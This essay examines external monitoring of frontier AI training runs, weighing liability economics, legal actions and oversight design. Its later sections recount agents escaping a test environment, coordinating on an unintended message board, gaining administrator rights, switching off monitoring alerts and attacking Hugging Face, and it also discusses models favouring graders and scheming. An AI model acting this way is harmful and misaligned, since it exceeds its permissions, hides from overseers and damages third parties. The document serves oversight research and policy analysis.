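# Continuous monitoring of frontier AI training: when it is justified, what limits it and who answers for it

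## What monitoring a training run means

Continuous monitoring of frontier AI training means that someone receives a steady flow of information about an AI model while its developer is still training it, and uses that information to judge whether the model is becoming dangerous. A training run is the process, lasting weeks or months, in which software adjusts a model's internal numbers using data and tasks. Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the time, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Monitors watch a run because the resulting model may be powerful, even if they do not suspect wrongdoing. They hope to find, among other things, unknown risks, meaning dangers that nobody has yet written a rule, test or threshold to catch.

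Until recently, outsiders mostly saw a model when it was almost finished. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues against that practice. It cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The break-in happened during internal testing, so a check on the finished model would have come too late. The strength of that argument depends on what happens at each stage of a run and who can see it.

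### The stages of a run

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the model a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or parts of words). At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Engineers follow progress through the loss, which is the average of −ln *p* over all positions, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 10% gives a loss of about 2.3 at that position, and 50% gives about 0.7. The loss measures only how well the model predicts tokens, so two models can have the same loss even if one has learned more chemistry and the other more grammar.

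The developer's engineers see the loss, the data mixture and the state of the hardware, but outsiders usually see none of this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing and training information among the things the company considers commercially sensitive and will not publish. Even the date of a run tends to become public only when the developer chooses to announce it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the company had delayed pretraining its latest model from November to January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

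A pretrained model can continue almost any text but is not yet good at carrying out work, so the developer trains it further with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at each of a set of tasks, such as repairing a faulty program. A grader, which may be a test program or another AI model, scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers call the record of one attempt a rollout. It contains what the model wrote, which tools it used and what those tools returned. A person who reads a rollout can see how the model earned its score, including whether it cheated, which the loss curve does not show. But a large run produces more rollouts than people can read, so developers also use automated monitors, often AI models themselves, to scan activity and flag some of it for review.

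Rollouts normally stay inside the company too. OpenAI made an exception in November 2026, when it agreed to let METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, study its largest reinforcement learning run to date. The newsletter writer thezvi reproduces the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR may sample rollouts, saved copies of the model and the records of OpenAI's own monitors for that run.

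Those saved copies are called checkpoints. The developer stores all the model's weights at intervals during training, mainly so that a run can resume after a hardware failure. Checkpoints are also useful for oversight, because a tester can question one separately while the run continues and compare it with earlier and later ones. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI in which researchers found that models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over the user's instructions as reinforcement learning proceeds. A tester who had only the last checkpoint might notice such a preference but could not tell when it arose.

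Outsiders have seen checkpoints more often than any other material that training produces. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests on early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. The company told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, in a survey response that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the evaluator reaches the checkpoint through an API, an interface that passes prompts in and answers out. The evaluator can see how the model answers, but not the rollouts that produced the model or the permissions and monitors that surround it inside the company.

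That gap matters most in internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model in its own research, development and operations, often before public release. By then the model may be writing the company's code, running its experiments and helping to build the next model. Apollo Research suggests that a model might, for example, start running unauthorised copies of itself or try to corrupt its successor. Both dangers depend on the company's controls as much as on the model. Outside scrutiny of this stage includes METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which the models reason before they answer. Anthropic has since decided to wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic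 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Release is the last and most visible stage. Customers use the model, independent researchers test it, and the developer usually publishes its own test results. The stages overlap, since checkpoints accumulate throughout and internal use can begin while training continues. Developers already recognise in their own rules that release can be too late to act. OpenAI's policy, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), requires the company to reduce the risk from a model with a "High" level of capability before deploying it. At the "Critical" level, the company must have safeguards in place during development, whatever its plans for release.

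### Four forms of oversight

Evaluation, audit, monitoring and investigation of AI companies differ in what triggers them and in what the overseer may demand, though people use the terms almost interchangeably.

| Activity | Trigger | Frequency | Access | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | A planned launch | Once per model, sometimes on several checkpoints | The model, usually through an API | A test result; the developer decides whether to add safeguards or wait |
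| Periodic audit | A date in the calendar | Yearly or at another set interval | Documents, records and interviews | A report on whether the developer meets a stated standard |
| Continuous supervision | The developer's position at the frontier | Standing | Broad, with the supervisor choosing what to examine | Questions and requests for change; orders, if the law gives that power |
| Criminal or civil investigation | Suspicion of a violation or harm | Once per case | Evidence that bears on the suspicion, by compulsion if necessary | Charges, penalties, damages or no action |

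Part of the confusion arises because the same organisation can do several of these things. METR has tested checkpoints through an API. METR (2026) also reviewed one section of a risk report by Anthropic, judging the company's written argument about the danger of AI models that automate research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had a fixed window, from 16 February to 16 March 2026, as an audit would, but METR was assessing a risk and had no settled standard to apply. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR took part in an inquiry at OpenAI. An incident prompted the inquiry, as with a police investigation, but the investigators had no power to compel anything. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could neither query the model involved nor directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

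A government investigation starts from an alleged wrong and works backwards. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The US Justice Department has set up a task force to organise its criminal and civil enforcement on AI. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that other parts of the department are to notify the task force, at its request, when they seek to open an investigation. Such cases can punish and compensate, but they are poorly suited to a danger that has not yet hurt anyone and that no statute mentions.

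Audits and supervision are easy to confuse because neither requires suspicion of wrongdoing. An auditor needs a standard to check against. Under Illinois' SB 315, for instance, a large developer must hire a third party each year to check its compliance with the statute's requirements on safety frameworks. The developer can pass that audit despite a new danger that the requirements don't cover. A supervisor may investigate whatever looks worrying, and so is more likely to find problems that nobody listed in advance. This discretion also means that a company cannot know beforehand exactly what the supervisor will ask for or how the supervisor will respond to the answer.

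### Degrees of continuity

Monitoring can be more or less continuous. At its least frequent, it consists of a written report from the developer every quarter, and a two-month run can begin and end between two reports. A live data feed sends the monitoring body chosen measurements as they arise, such as the loss, the computing power in use or the number of alerts from automated monitors. Staff on site can follow a run more closely still, by opening internal tools and asking an engineer why a graph has changed direction. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have had office space, company hardware and internal tools at Anthropic since October 2026.

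Faster monitoring on this scale is not always deeper. A feed is faster than any visitor, but it carries only the quantities that somebody thought to measure, which makes it less useful for finding unknown risks. Staff on site can follow up a surprise, but their stay may be short. Charnock and colleagues report that in METR's pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, one person spent three weeks looking for weaknesses by attacking part of the system the company uses to monitor its internal agents. The inquiry at OpenAI had six days on site, and neither exercise was continuous in any useful sense.

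Charnock and colleagues separate how long an assessment lasts (fixed, flexible or indefinite) from what decides its timing (the developer's discretion, a schedule, an event or an unannounced visit by the evaluator). They recommend continuous access for evaluators and a detailed public report at least quarterly. How often the monitoring body looks and how often it must report are separate choices. Under this scheme, evaluators could learn of a problem within days, while the public might wait three months.

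### Who does the monitoring

The monitoring body, meaning whoever receives the information and judges it, can be the developer, a private evaluator or the state. Developers always do some of the monitoring because they run the training and understand it best. METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies in December 2025. Nine of the policies covered the timing or frequency of tests, and eight set conditions for halting development. The difficulty with relying on developers is that one that finds a reason to stop also bears the losses from stopping.

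A private evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research has less at stake in the result than the developer does, but it can see only what its contract with the developer allows. A state agency can have statutory power to monitor a training run without the developer's consent. It also answers to courts and legislatures, at least in principle, but it has to find staff who can understand the run.

These categories are only a limited guide to how much power a monitor has over a developer. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had worked with the American and British AI safety institutes as well as private laboratories. The institutes are government bodies, but they were taking part in a testing programme that OpenAI had arranged. In Illinois, by contrast, the law requires developers to let a private auditor in.

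### The question

Monitoring a training run raises the question of whether anyone may be watched in this way when they have broken no rule, and if so on what terms. The argument for monitoring is that if a model can do serious harm before release, and nobody can specify that harm in advance, waiting for a violation may mean acting only after the damage is done. The argument against it is an old objection to searches without suspicion, which holds that a search with no specific target has no natural limit and that the people conducting it can always find a reason to continue.

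The objection has more force than the phrase "monitoring a model" suggests, because the evidence about a model lies in a company's trade secrets and its employees' conversations. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a safety researcher criticised OpenAI's arrangements for outside assessors, partly because none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. The complaint is reasonable from an evaluator's point of view, since staff often discuss a problem long before anyone writes a report about it. But such access would also let outsiders read the working conversations of people whom nobody suspects of anything. An answer to the question therefore has to specify what a monitoring body may see, what it may do with the information and who can call it to account.

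In early December 2026, outsiders had access to training at Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies had chosen to give it. Both had signed a White House accord on AI whose signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The statutes relied mostly on documents and reports. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and Illinois law adds a yearly audit. In his 30 November essay, Amodei called for legislation that would go further, with mandatory testing and evaluators working inside the companies.

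## Why look for unknown risks instead of waiting for a violation

The legislation that Amodei wants would apply to developers before anything had gone wrong. Much of the law on dangerous activity instead lets people go about their business but makes them pay if they hurt someone, which lawyers call ex post liability. Ex ante oversight, meaning rules and checks that apply before harm occurs, costs money every time, including the many times when nothing would have happened anyway. Anyone arguing for monitoring training runs therefore has to start with what liability fails to do.

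### What liability does well

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) provides a standard framework for comparing the two. It bases the choice on whether a public authority or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the party that causes the harm could pay for all of it, whether that party would be sued, and what each system costs to administer.

Liability normally works well when a company understands its risks better than regulators do. A company that expects to pay for accidents will use what it knows to prevent them, and no official has to learn the business first. Frontier developers understand their models better than any agency does, but this favours liability only if they know the risk or could easily discover it. When neither side knows about a risk, someone has to look for it. The threat of a lawsuit gives developers only a weak reason to look,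 because courts sometimes excuse a defendant for harm that nobody could have foreseen. A developer that looks, finds a warning sign and carries on will have more trouble using that excuse than one that never looked.

Liability is also cheaper to administer than regulation. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, explains why with the example of restaurant sprinklers. Sprinklers cost $2,000 and cut the risk of a fire that does $100,000 of harm from 4% to 1%. They are worth buying because they reduce the expected harm from $4,000 to $1,000. If it costs $500 to check whether a restaurant has them, an inspector who visits every restaurant spends $500 on each. Under a negligence rule, a restaurant pays for a fire only if it failed to take proper care, and a court checks only after a fire. Restaurants still install sprinklers, because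 going without them means an expected bill of $4,000. Fires then break out in 1% of restaurants, so checking costs an average of $5 per restaurant. Random inspections cost less than inspecting every restaurant, but under Shavell's assumptions they always cost more than the negligence rule.

One of those assumptions is that the restaurant can pay for the harm. A restaurant with $40,000 in assets can lose no more than that, so going without sprinklers has an expected cost to its owner of $1,600. Sprinklers cost $2,000, so the owner will leave them out. Shavell accepts that regulation can be the better choice when assets are far enough below the harm.

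### A developer that cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied parties that cannot pay in full what they owe after a court has found them liable. He pointed out that firms can be in this position as well as individuals, even after one counts their insurance. For a frontier developer the gap could be very large. Suppose that a company has assets of $50bn, that its model does $500bn of harm, and that the victims have a 50% chance of suing successfully. The victims can collect at most $50bn, and they collect it half the time:

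0.5 × $50bn = $25bn, which is 5% of $500bn

The figures are invented, but they show how the incentive weakens. If a training run has a one in 1,000 chance of causing the disaster, and a precaution costing $50m halves that chance, society gains $250m on average. The developer's expected bill falls only from $25m to $12.5m, so it does better to skip the precaution. Even if the law excused any developer that took the precaution from liability, the developer would save only $25m by spending $50m.

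The 50% may be too high. Victims have to learn that they were harmed and by whom, and after a break-in by an AI agent, they may learn this late or never. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

Economists usually propose raising damages to make up for injurers who are never sued. If injurers escape half the time, a court doubles the award. But a company with $50bn cannot pay a $500bn award, so doubling it to $1 trillion has no effect. Compulsory insurance is more promising, but it improves a developer's behaviour only if the insurer can see what precautions the developer takes and sets the premium accordingly. An insurer covering a training run would have to look inside it, which would make the insurer a monitoring body.

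Executives also have motives besides money. They have reputations to protect, and they would live through the same disaster as everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators in during 2026 though no statute required it, which we would not expect from the 5% figure alone. But a public policy that depends on such motives works only while the people in charge have them.

Shavell concluded in 1984 that existing practice was broadly sensible in leaving the activities behind ordinary accidents mainly to liability and directly regulating those with significant hazards to health or the environment. If frontier training can do harm on the scale of the example, it belongs among the regulated activities. But it is difficult to regulate because someone who monitors a run for unknown risks has no list of required equipment to check, whereas a fire inspector can look for sprinklers.

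### When monitoring is worth its cost

Monitoring pays for itself when the harm that it can be expected to prevent is greater than everything it costs. For a single training run the condition is

*p* × *d* × *r* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the run leads to the harm, *d* the chance that monitoring detects the danger in time, *r* the chance that the response works, *H* the size of the harm and *C* the total cost. With a probability of 0.001, a 30% chance of detection, a 50% chance that the response works and harm of $500bn, the benefit is

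0.001 × 0.3 × 0.5 × $500bn = $75m per run

A monitoring body that cost $10m a run would easily meet this condition. But the developer would be unlikely to pay for it, because the developer bears only 5% of the harm, so monitoring would reduce its liability by only $3.75m.

Salaries and office space are the smaller part of *C*. Engineers lose time answering questions, a thief might exploit the access given to outsiders, and staff lose some privacy when outsiders read their messages. If each false alarm stops a run and costs $15m in idle computers and lost time, five use up the whole $75m. A more sensitive monitor has a higher chance of detection but normally raises more false alarms, so the most sensitive monitor is rarely the best.

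The 30% chance of detection is easy to overstate, because it should include only dangers that the developer would otherwise have missed or ignored. If the developer's own staff would have dealt with two thirds of them anyway, outside monitoring contributes only 10%, and the benefit drops to $25m. The chance that the response works depends mainly on the monitoring body's power. A body that may write a report but cannot delay anything must rely on the developer to act, and if nobody acts, even good detection has no benefit.

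### Risks with no known probability

Nobody measured the 0.001, because there are no records of catastrophes caused by training runs. Insurers can price car insurance because they have records of millions of accidents. With an unknown risk, nobody can even describe the event to count. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where one can state the odds, from uncertainty, where one cannot.

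This gap greatly affects the result. At one chance in 100, the benefit is $750m a run. At one in a million, it is $75,000, which is not enough to pay one evaluator for a year. A scheme that costs $10m breaks even at about one in 7,500, and no one can say with confidence whether the true probability is higher or lower.

Experience will not soon show how low the chance of disaster is. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* trials without an event, one can be 95% confident only that its probability is below about 3/*n*. Thirty training runs without a disaster would show that the chance per run is under 10%, and it would take about 22,500 to show that it is below one in 7,500. Each new run also produces a different and usually more capable model, so earlier runs become weaker and weaker evidence about the next.

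A common reply is the precautionary principle, which holds that people should guard against grave or irreversible harm without waiting for proof. One version compares the worst regrets, which does not require knowing how likely the run is to be dangerous. If society pays for monitoring and the run was harmless, it has wasted $10m. If the run was dangerous and nobody monitored it, society has given up a 15% chance (0.3 × 0.5) of averting $500bn in harm, which is worth $75bn. Anyone who wants to minimize the largest possible regret will choose to monitor.

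This argument applies to far too many things. One can imagine a $500bn disaster starting in a university laboratory or on a hobbyist's computer, and the same comparison then favours monitoring those. It can also be used against monitoring. Someone might steal a dangerous model through the monitoring body's access, or a government might use that access to seize the technology for its own ends, and either could do as much harm as the disaster the monitors were meant to prevent. Precaution therefore needs some evidence that a danger is serious and not merely conceivable. There is some for frontier training, because developers have reported models doing things in testing that nobody intended. Most of these surprises did limited damage, and they can't be used to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but they give more reason to monitor a frontier run than a hobbyist's computer.

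People who distrust precaution often prefer an argument based on keeping options open. Some steps in training are hard to undo. Nobody can examine a deleted rollout or reliably recall a model that has copied itself to outside machines. It may therefore be worth paying to learn more before taking such a step. Suppose that finishing a run is worth $1bn if the model is safe and costs $500bn if it is not. Finishing makes sense only if the chance of danger is below about one in 500. An observation has value only if it could move a reasonable person's estimate of that chance from one side of the threshold to the other.

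This is a better argument than precaution, though the probability of a catastrophe is still unknown. It requires only that the evidence could plausibly change a decision, which is easier to judge than the chance of a catastrophe. But like precaution, it also gives reasons against acting. An outsider who has read a trade secret can't forget it on request, and governments seldom close agencies once they are staffed. A long pause also gives up options if a competitor keeps training in the meantime. So the argument best supports cheap, reversible steps: keeping rollouts and checkpoints, letting someone competent examine them, and ending the arrangement on a set date unless there is a reason to renew it. It gives much less support to stopping a run for months because of weak evidence.

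### What punishment needs and monitoring does not

Criminal punishment requires a rule that already existed, an act that broke it, proof of the act, and a responsible defendant. These requirements protect people from arbitrary power, but an unknown risk can make each of them impossible to meet. Legislators cannot specifically forbid behaviour that nobody has imagined. Before the harm, there may be no act except ordinary training. The proof is in the company's own records. Responsibility is also uncertain, since OpenAI itself described its agents as able to "take dangerous actions that no human directed" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

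Civil law is less demanding, because a plaintiff does not have to show a crime and can win on weaker proof. But Shavell cites the American rule that courts will not recognise a negligence claim unless the plaintiff has already suffered actual loss or damage. A dangerous training run that luckily harmed nobody would therefore give no one a negligence claim, even if the next run were likely to go worse.

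An unexplained change in a graph is enough reason for a monitor to ask a question, and the monitor can ask it without accusing anyone. Monitoring therefore suits unknown risks, but it is also open to the old objection to searches without suspicion, since a monitor, unlike a prosecutor, never has to prove a charge or drop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has extended the argument for looking early to preventive policing of entire populations.

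A worrying pattern in a model's behaviour can justify more tests, a new safeguard or a short delay. It should not lead to a fine, because the developer may have broken no rule and had no warning that the pattern mattered. A government that also wants to punish developers for such patterns should first write a rule that covers them.

### The California lawsuit and the federal inquiry

Authorities can investigate and sue once something has gone wrong, as they did after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. Reuters describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

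California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on two statutes, neither written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code, section 17200 and following) forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI falsely told the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. Section 3494 of the Civil Code deals with public nuisances, which are harms to a whole community. Bonta argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance because it endangers anyone whose computers are connected to the internet.

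The state's deception claim depends on OpenAI's public statements, although the danger came from its testing. A developer that trained in the same way but made no promises would avoid this claim, though it would still face the claims of unfairness and nuisance.

The complaint includes OpenAI's admission to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes the other 79 sound similar. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) rightly points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but it is hard to tell because, Bonta alleges, OpenAI refused to give details of the full set and answered his subpoenas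 mostly with public material and redacted messages.

The allegations remain unproven, and OpenAI disputes them. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that California's suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with the attorney general.

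If California wins, the fines may be small. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement or every misled customer, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. More importantly, the state asks the court to order OpenAI to develop and test its models safely. Someone would have to check whether the company obeyed, so a suit over past conduct could lead to continuing oversight on terms set by a judge.

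The federal inquiry is at an earlier stage. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, opened it in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, and confirmed it publicly on 30 September. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) explains that the commission is looking into unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, and that its investigations can end in civil penalties. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing material and content about privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. An unnamed source cited in that article said the commission also plans to seek testimony from top executives.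 Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, noted at the start of October that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

Monitoring might have caught problems before the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had left the testing environment and were misusing other people's resources. International Business Times UK adds an allegation that OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June, a month before the attack. If those accounts are right, a monitoring body with access to the records of these tests might have asked about the early cases while they were still minor, and compared OpenAI's public assurances with its logs. It would also have had a list of incidents as they occurred, instead of having to dispute one afterwards.

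This argument relies on hindsight, however. OpenAI had the warning signs, and by the state's account its staff failed to act on them. Outsiders reading the same logs might have missed them too, especially among thousands of harmless oddities. The Associated Press, citing the state's filing, also reports that OpenAI found that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. An outside body that relied on those alerts could have received none. People would have had to look at the underlying activity to detect the problem, and someone would have needed the power to halt the tests on their advice to prevent it. Monitoring would have improved the odds, but nobody can say by how much.

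### The case for resilience

Some critics accept that AI can do serious harm but think it is a mistake to concentrate on catching that harm in advance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued for resilience, meaning society's ability to anticipate, withstand and recover from disruption by AI. The Los Angeles Times quotes their comparison with driving, which societies made safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, without stopping people from driving. Altman and Pachocki also want power over AI to be widely distributed, so that more people can help build the defences. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because it would leave the company free to train its models, but that does not make the argument wrong.

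Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a fuller case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. That would leave time to adapt. In their view, precaution and advance risk analysis suit AI badly because risks are hard to identify before a technology is in use. Much of the harm also depends on context that the model lacks. A persuasive email may be marketing or fraud, and a mail filter at the receiving end can often distinguish them better than the model can. Narayanan and Kapoor think liability works better than advance control, though they acknowledge that causation is hard to prove and that fear of lawsuits can discourage useful work. They put most weight on resilience and warn that restricting the technology to a few trusted parties would concentrate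 power and create single points of failure.

The events of 2026 give this view some support. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Hugging Face's defences therefore worked before OpenAI's monitoring did. Good defences can also protect a hospital, for example, against models that no monitoring body will ever see, such as those of a foreign developer or a criminal group.

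But the expectation of slow adoption is less reassuring for this kind of incident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were experimental and ran inside OpenAI's research environment, so they could cause damage before businesses adopted them. Unlike most drivers who wear seat belts, who chose to be on the road, Hugging Face did not choose to be part of OpenAI's test. The California Attorney General argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to bear the cost of defending themselves against AI companies' unsafe experiments.

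The comparison with cars also depends on the size of the accidents. Engineers learned to make roads safer by studying a very large number of crashes, each small enough for the rest of society to respond to it. Resilience is a good strategy against frequent, small harms, but a poor one if the first serious failure is too large to recover from. The main disagreement is over how likely such a failure is. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is unlikely enough that policy should not centre on it, while supporters of monitoring think nobody knows enough to rely on that.

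Resilience and monitoring also need some of the same information. Defenders can repair a weakness sooner if a developer tells them that its models have learned to exploit it, and Reuters' account of late disclosures suggests that they often do not hear in time. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to collect better evidence on AI's risks and failures. The two camps are therefore closer than a choice between the two strategies implies, although supporting better evidence collection is not the same as endorsing permanent outside access to training.

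Better information would also strengthen liability, but only up to a point. If a monitoring body's records raised the victims' chance of a successful suit from 50% to 90%, the developer in the earlier example would expect to pay for 9% of the harm instead of 5%. Even if the suit were certain to succeed, the developer would pay for only 10%, because it has no more than $50bn to lose.

Apart from any role in preventing catastrophe, monitoring might benefit developers by making their liability more predictable. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that courts make errors, that the resulting unpredictability discourages firms from socially useful activity, and that it can be worthwhile to gather information beforehand on how risky firms are and set safety standards accordingly. They conclude that firms that meet the standards should be exempt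 from liability in some situations and face lower penalties in others. Shavell argues against immunity because regulators can examine only some aspects of a firm's behaviour, so compliance should not protect it from a negligence claim over the rest. For unknown risks, Shavell has the better argument. Finding nothing in a training run does not show that the run is safe, and if a report of no findings protected developers from liability, they would have good reason to prefer less thorough monitors.

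## What training shows and what monitoring misses

The value of a report of no findings depends on what the monitors could have seen. The attack on Hugging Face is a good example because OpenAI and METR both published long accounts of it on 26 August 2026. The attack happened while OpenAI was testing models, not training them, but similar behaviour had appeared in its training runs two months earlier.

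### The weeks before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI reports that on 8 May 2026 an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files it could not open. It spent a long time looking for a workaround and tried to reach the internet. On 12 May an agent in another run needed a missing file. It left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking any agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had intended. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, partly by using what they had read there.

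Staff noticed some of this at the time. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents going online without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software, and found that the agents were using the message board. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic disabled the package store, and responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

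The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the attack. OpenAI connected the two events the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. An outsider might have judged the 27 June alert more severely, if only because, unlike OpenAI, they were not waiting for the test results.

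METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a test before release would not have covered it.

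METR's inquiry did not cover how training had produced this behaviour, and the only evidence on that point comes from OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future inquiries to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether it emerged suddenly. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

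In another incident, an agent in an OpenAI training run contacted an outside chatbot without permission on 20 September 2026, and OpenAI stopped the run, according to the Press Trust of India.

### Loss curves and checkpoint tests

A training run produces at least seven kinds of records that could give a warning. They become useful at different times, and each also reveals information that the company or its staff might prefer to keep private.

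| Record | When it becomes useful | What else the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Loss curves and forecasts | From the first days | How efficiently the company trains, and when its next model may be ready |
| Tests on checkpoints | Once a checkpoint can attempt the test | How strong an unannounced model is |
| Training tasks and rewards | Before reinforcement learning begins | What the company teaches its models, and how |
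| Transcripts of agents at work | During reinforcement learning and internal use | Training methods and, in internal use, employees' code and messages |
| Written reasoning | During reinforcement learning and internal use | Text that a competitor could use to imitate the model |
| Internal activations | At any checkpoint | Details of the model's design |
| Security logs | Throughout | The layout of the company's network, and who worked on what and when |

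Engineers can forecast the loss of a large run before it begins. They train several small models, plot each one's loss against the computation it used, and extend the curve to the size of the planned run. If the actual loss strays from the forecast, something is probably wrong with the data or the hardware.

The loss is much less useful for finding dangers, because it is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in a million comes from text on weapons design, and the probability the model gives to the correct token there rises from 10% to 50%. The loss on that text falls by 1.6, but the overall loss falls by only 0.0000016, which nobody would notice.

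Abilities can also arrive faster than the loss suggests, because small gains on single steps can produce a large jump on a whole task. If a task has 20 steps that must all be done correctly, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time (0.9 to the 20th power). At 95% a step it completes the task 36% of the time, and at 99% it completes it 82% of the time. In reinforcement learning, engineers also watch the average score, which rises in the same way whether the model has learned to do the tasks or to cheat.

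Curves like these are therefore more useful for deciding when to look closely than what to look for. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests running further tests when a model passes the previous best on general benchmarks, including during training.

Tests on checkpoints measure skills more reliably than habits. A checkpoint that repairs a faulty program has the skill, though one that fails may only need better instructions or more time. A habit such as deceiving users may depend on details of the situation that the test leaves out.

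Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that intermediate checkpoints may reveal problems that the final one hides. Apollo is mainly worried about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A scheming model can escape detection only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and nobody can follow its reasoning. An early checkpoint may be worse at choosing when to misbehave than the finished model, or may still reason in plain words when the finished model does not.

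That is plausible, but Apollo admits it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. Nobody has yet found a scheming model outside experiments, so nobody can check whether the tests would detect one. Apollo also plans to run these assessments itself, so it has an interest in their becoming standard.

### Tasks, transcripts and written reasoning

Training tasks and their graders can give the earliest warning, because a reviewer can examine them before reinforcement learning begins. A good first step is to look for impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The trouble in May had also begun with tasks that agents had no proper way to finish.

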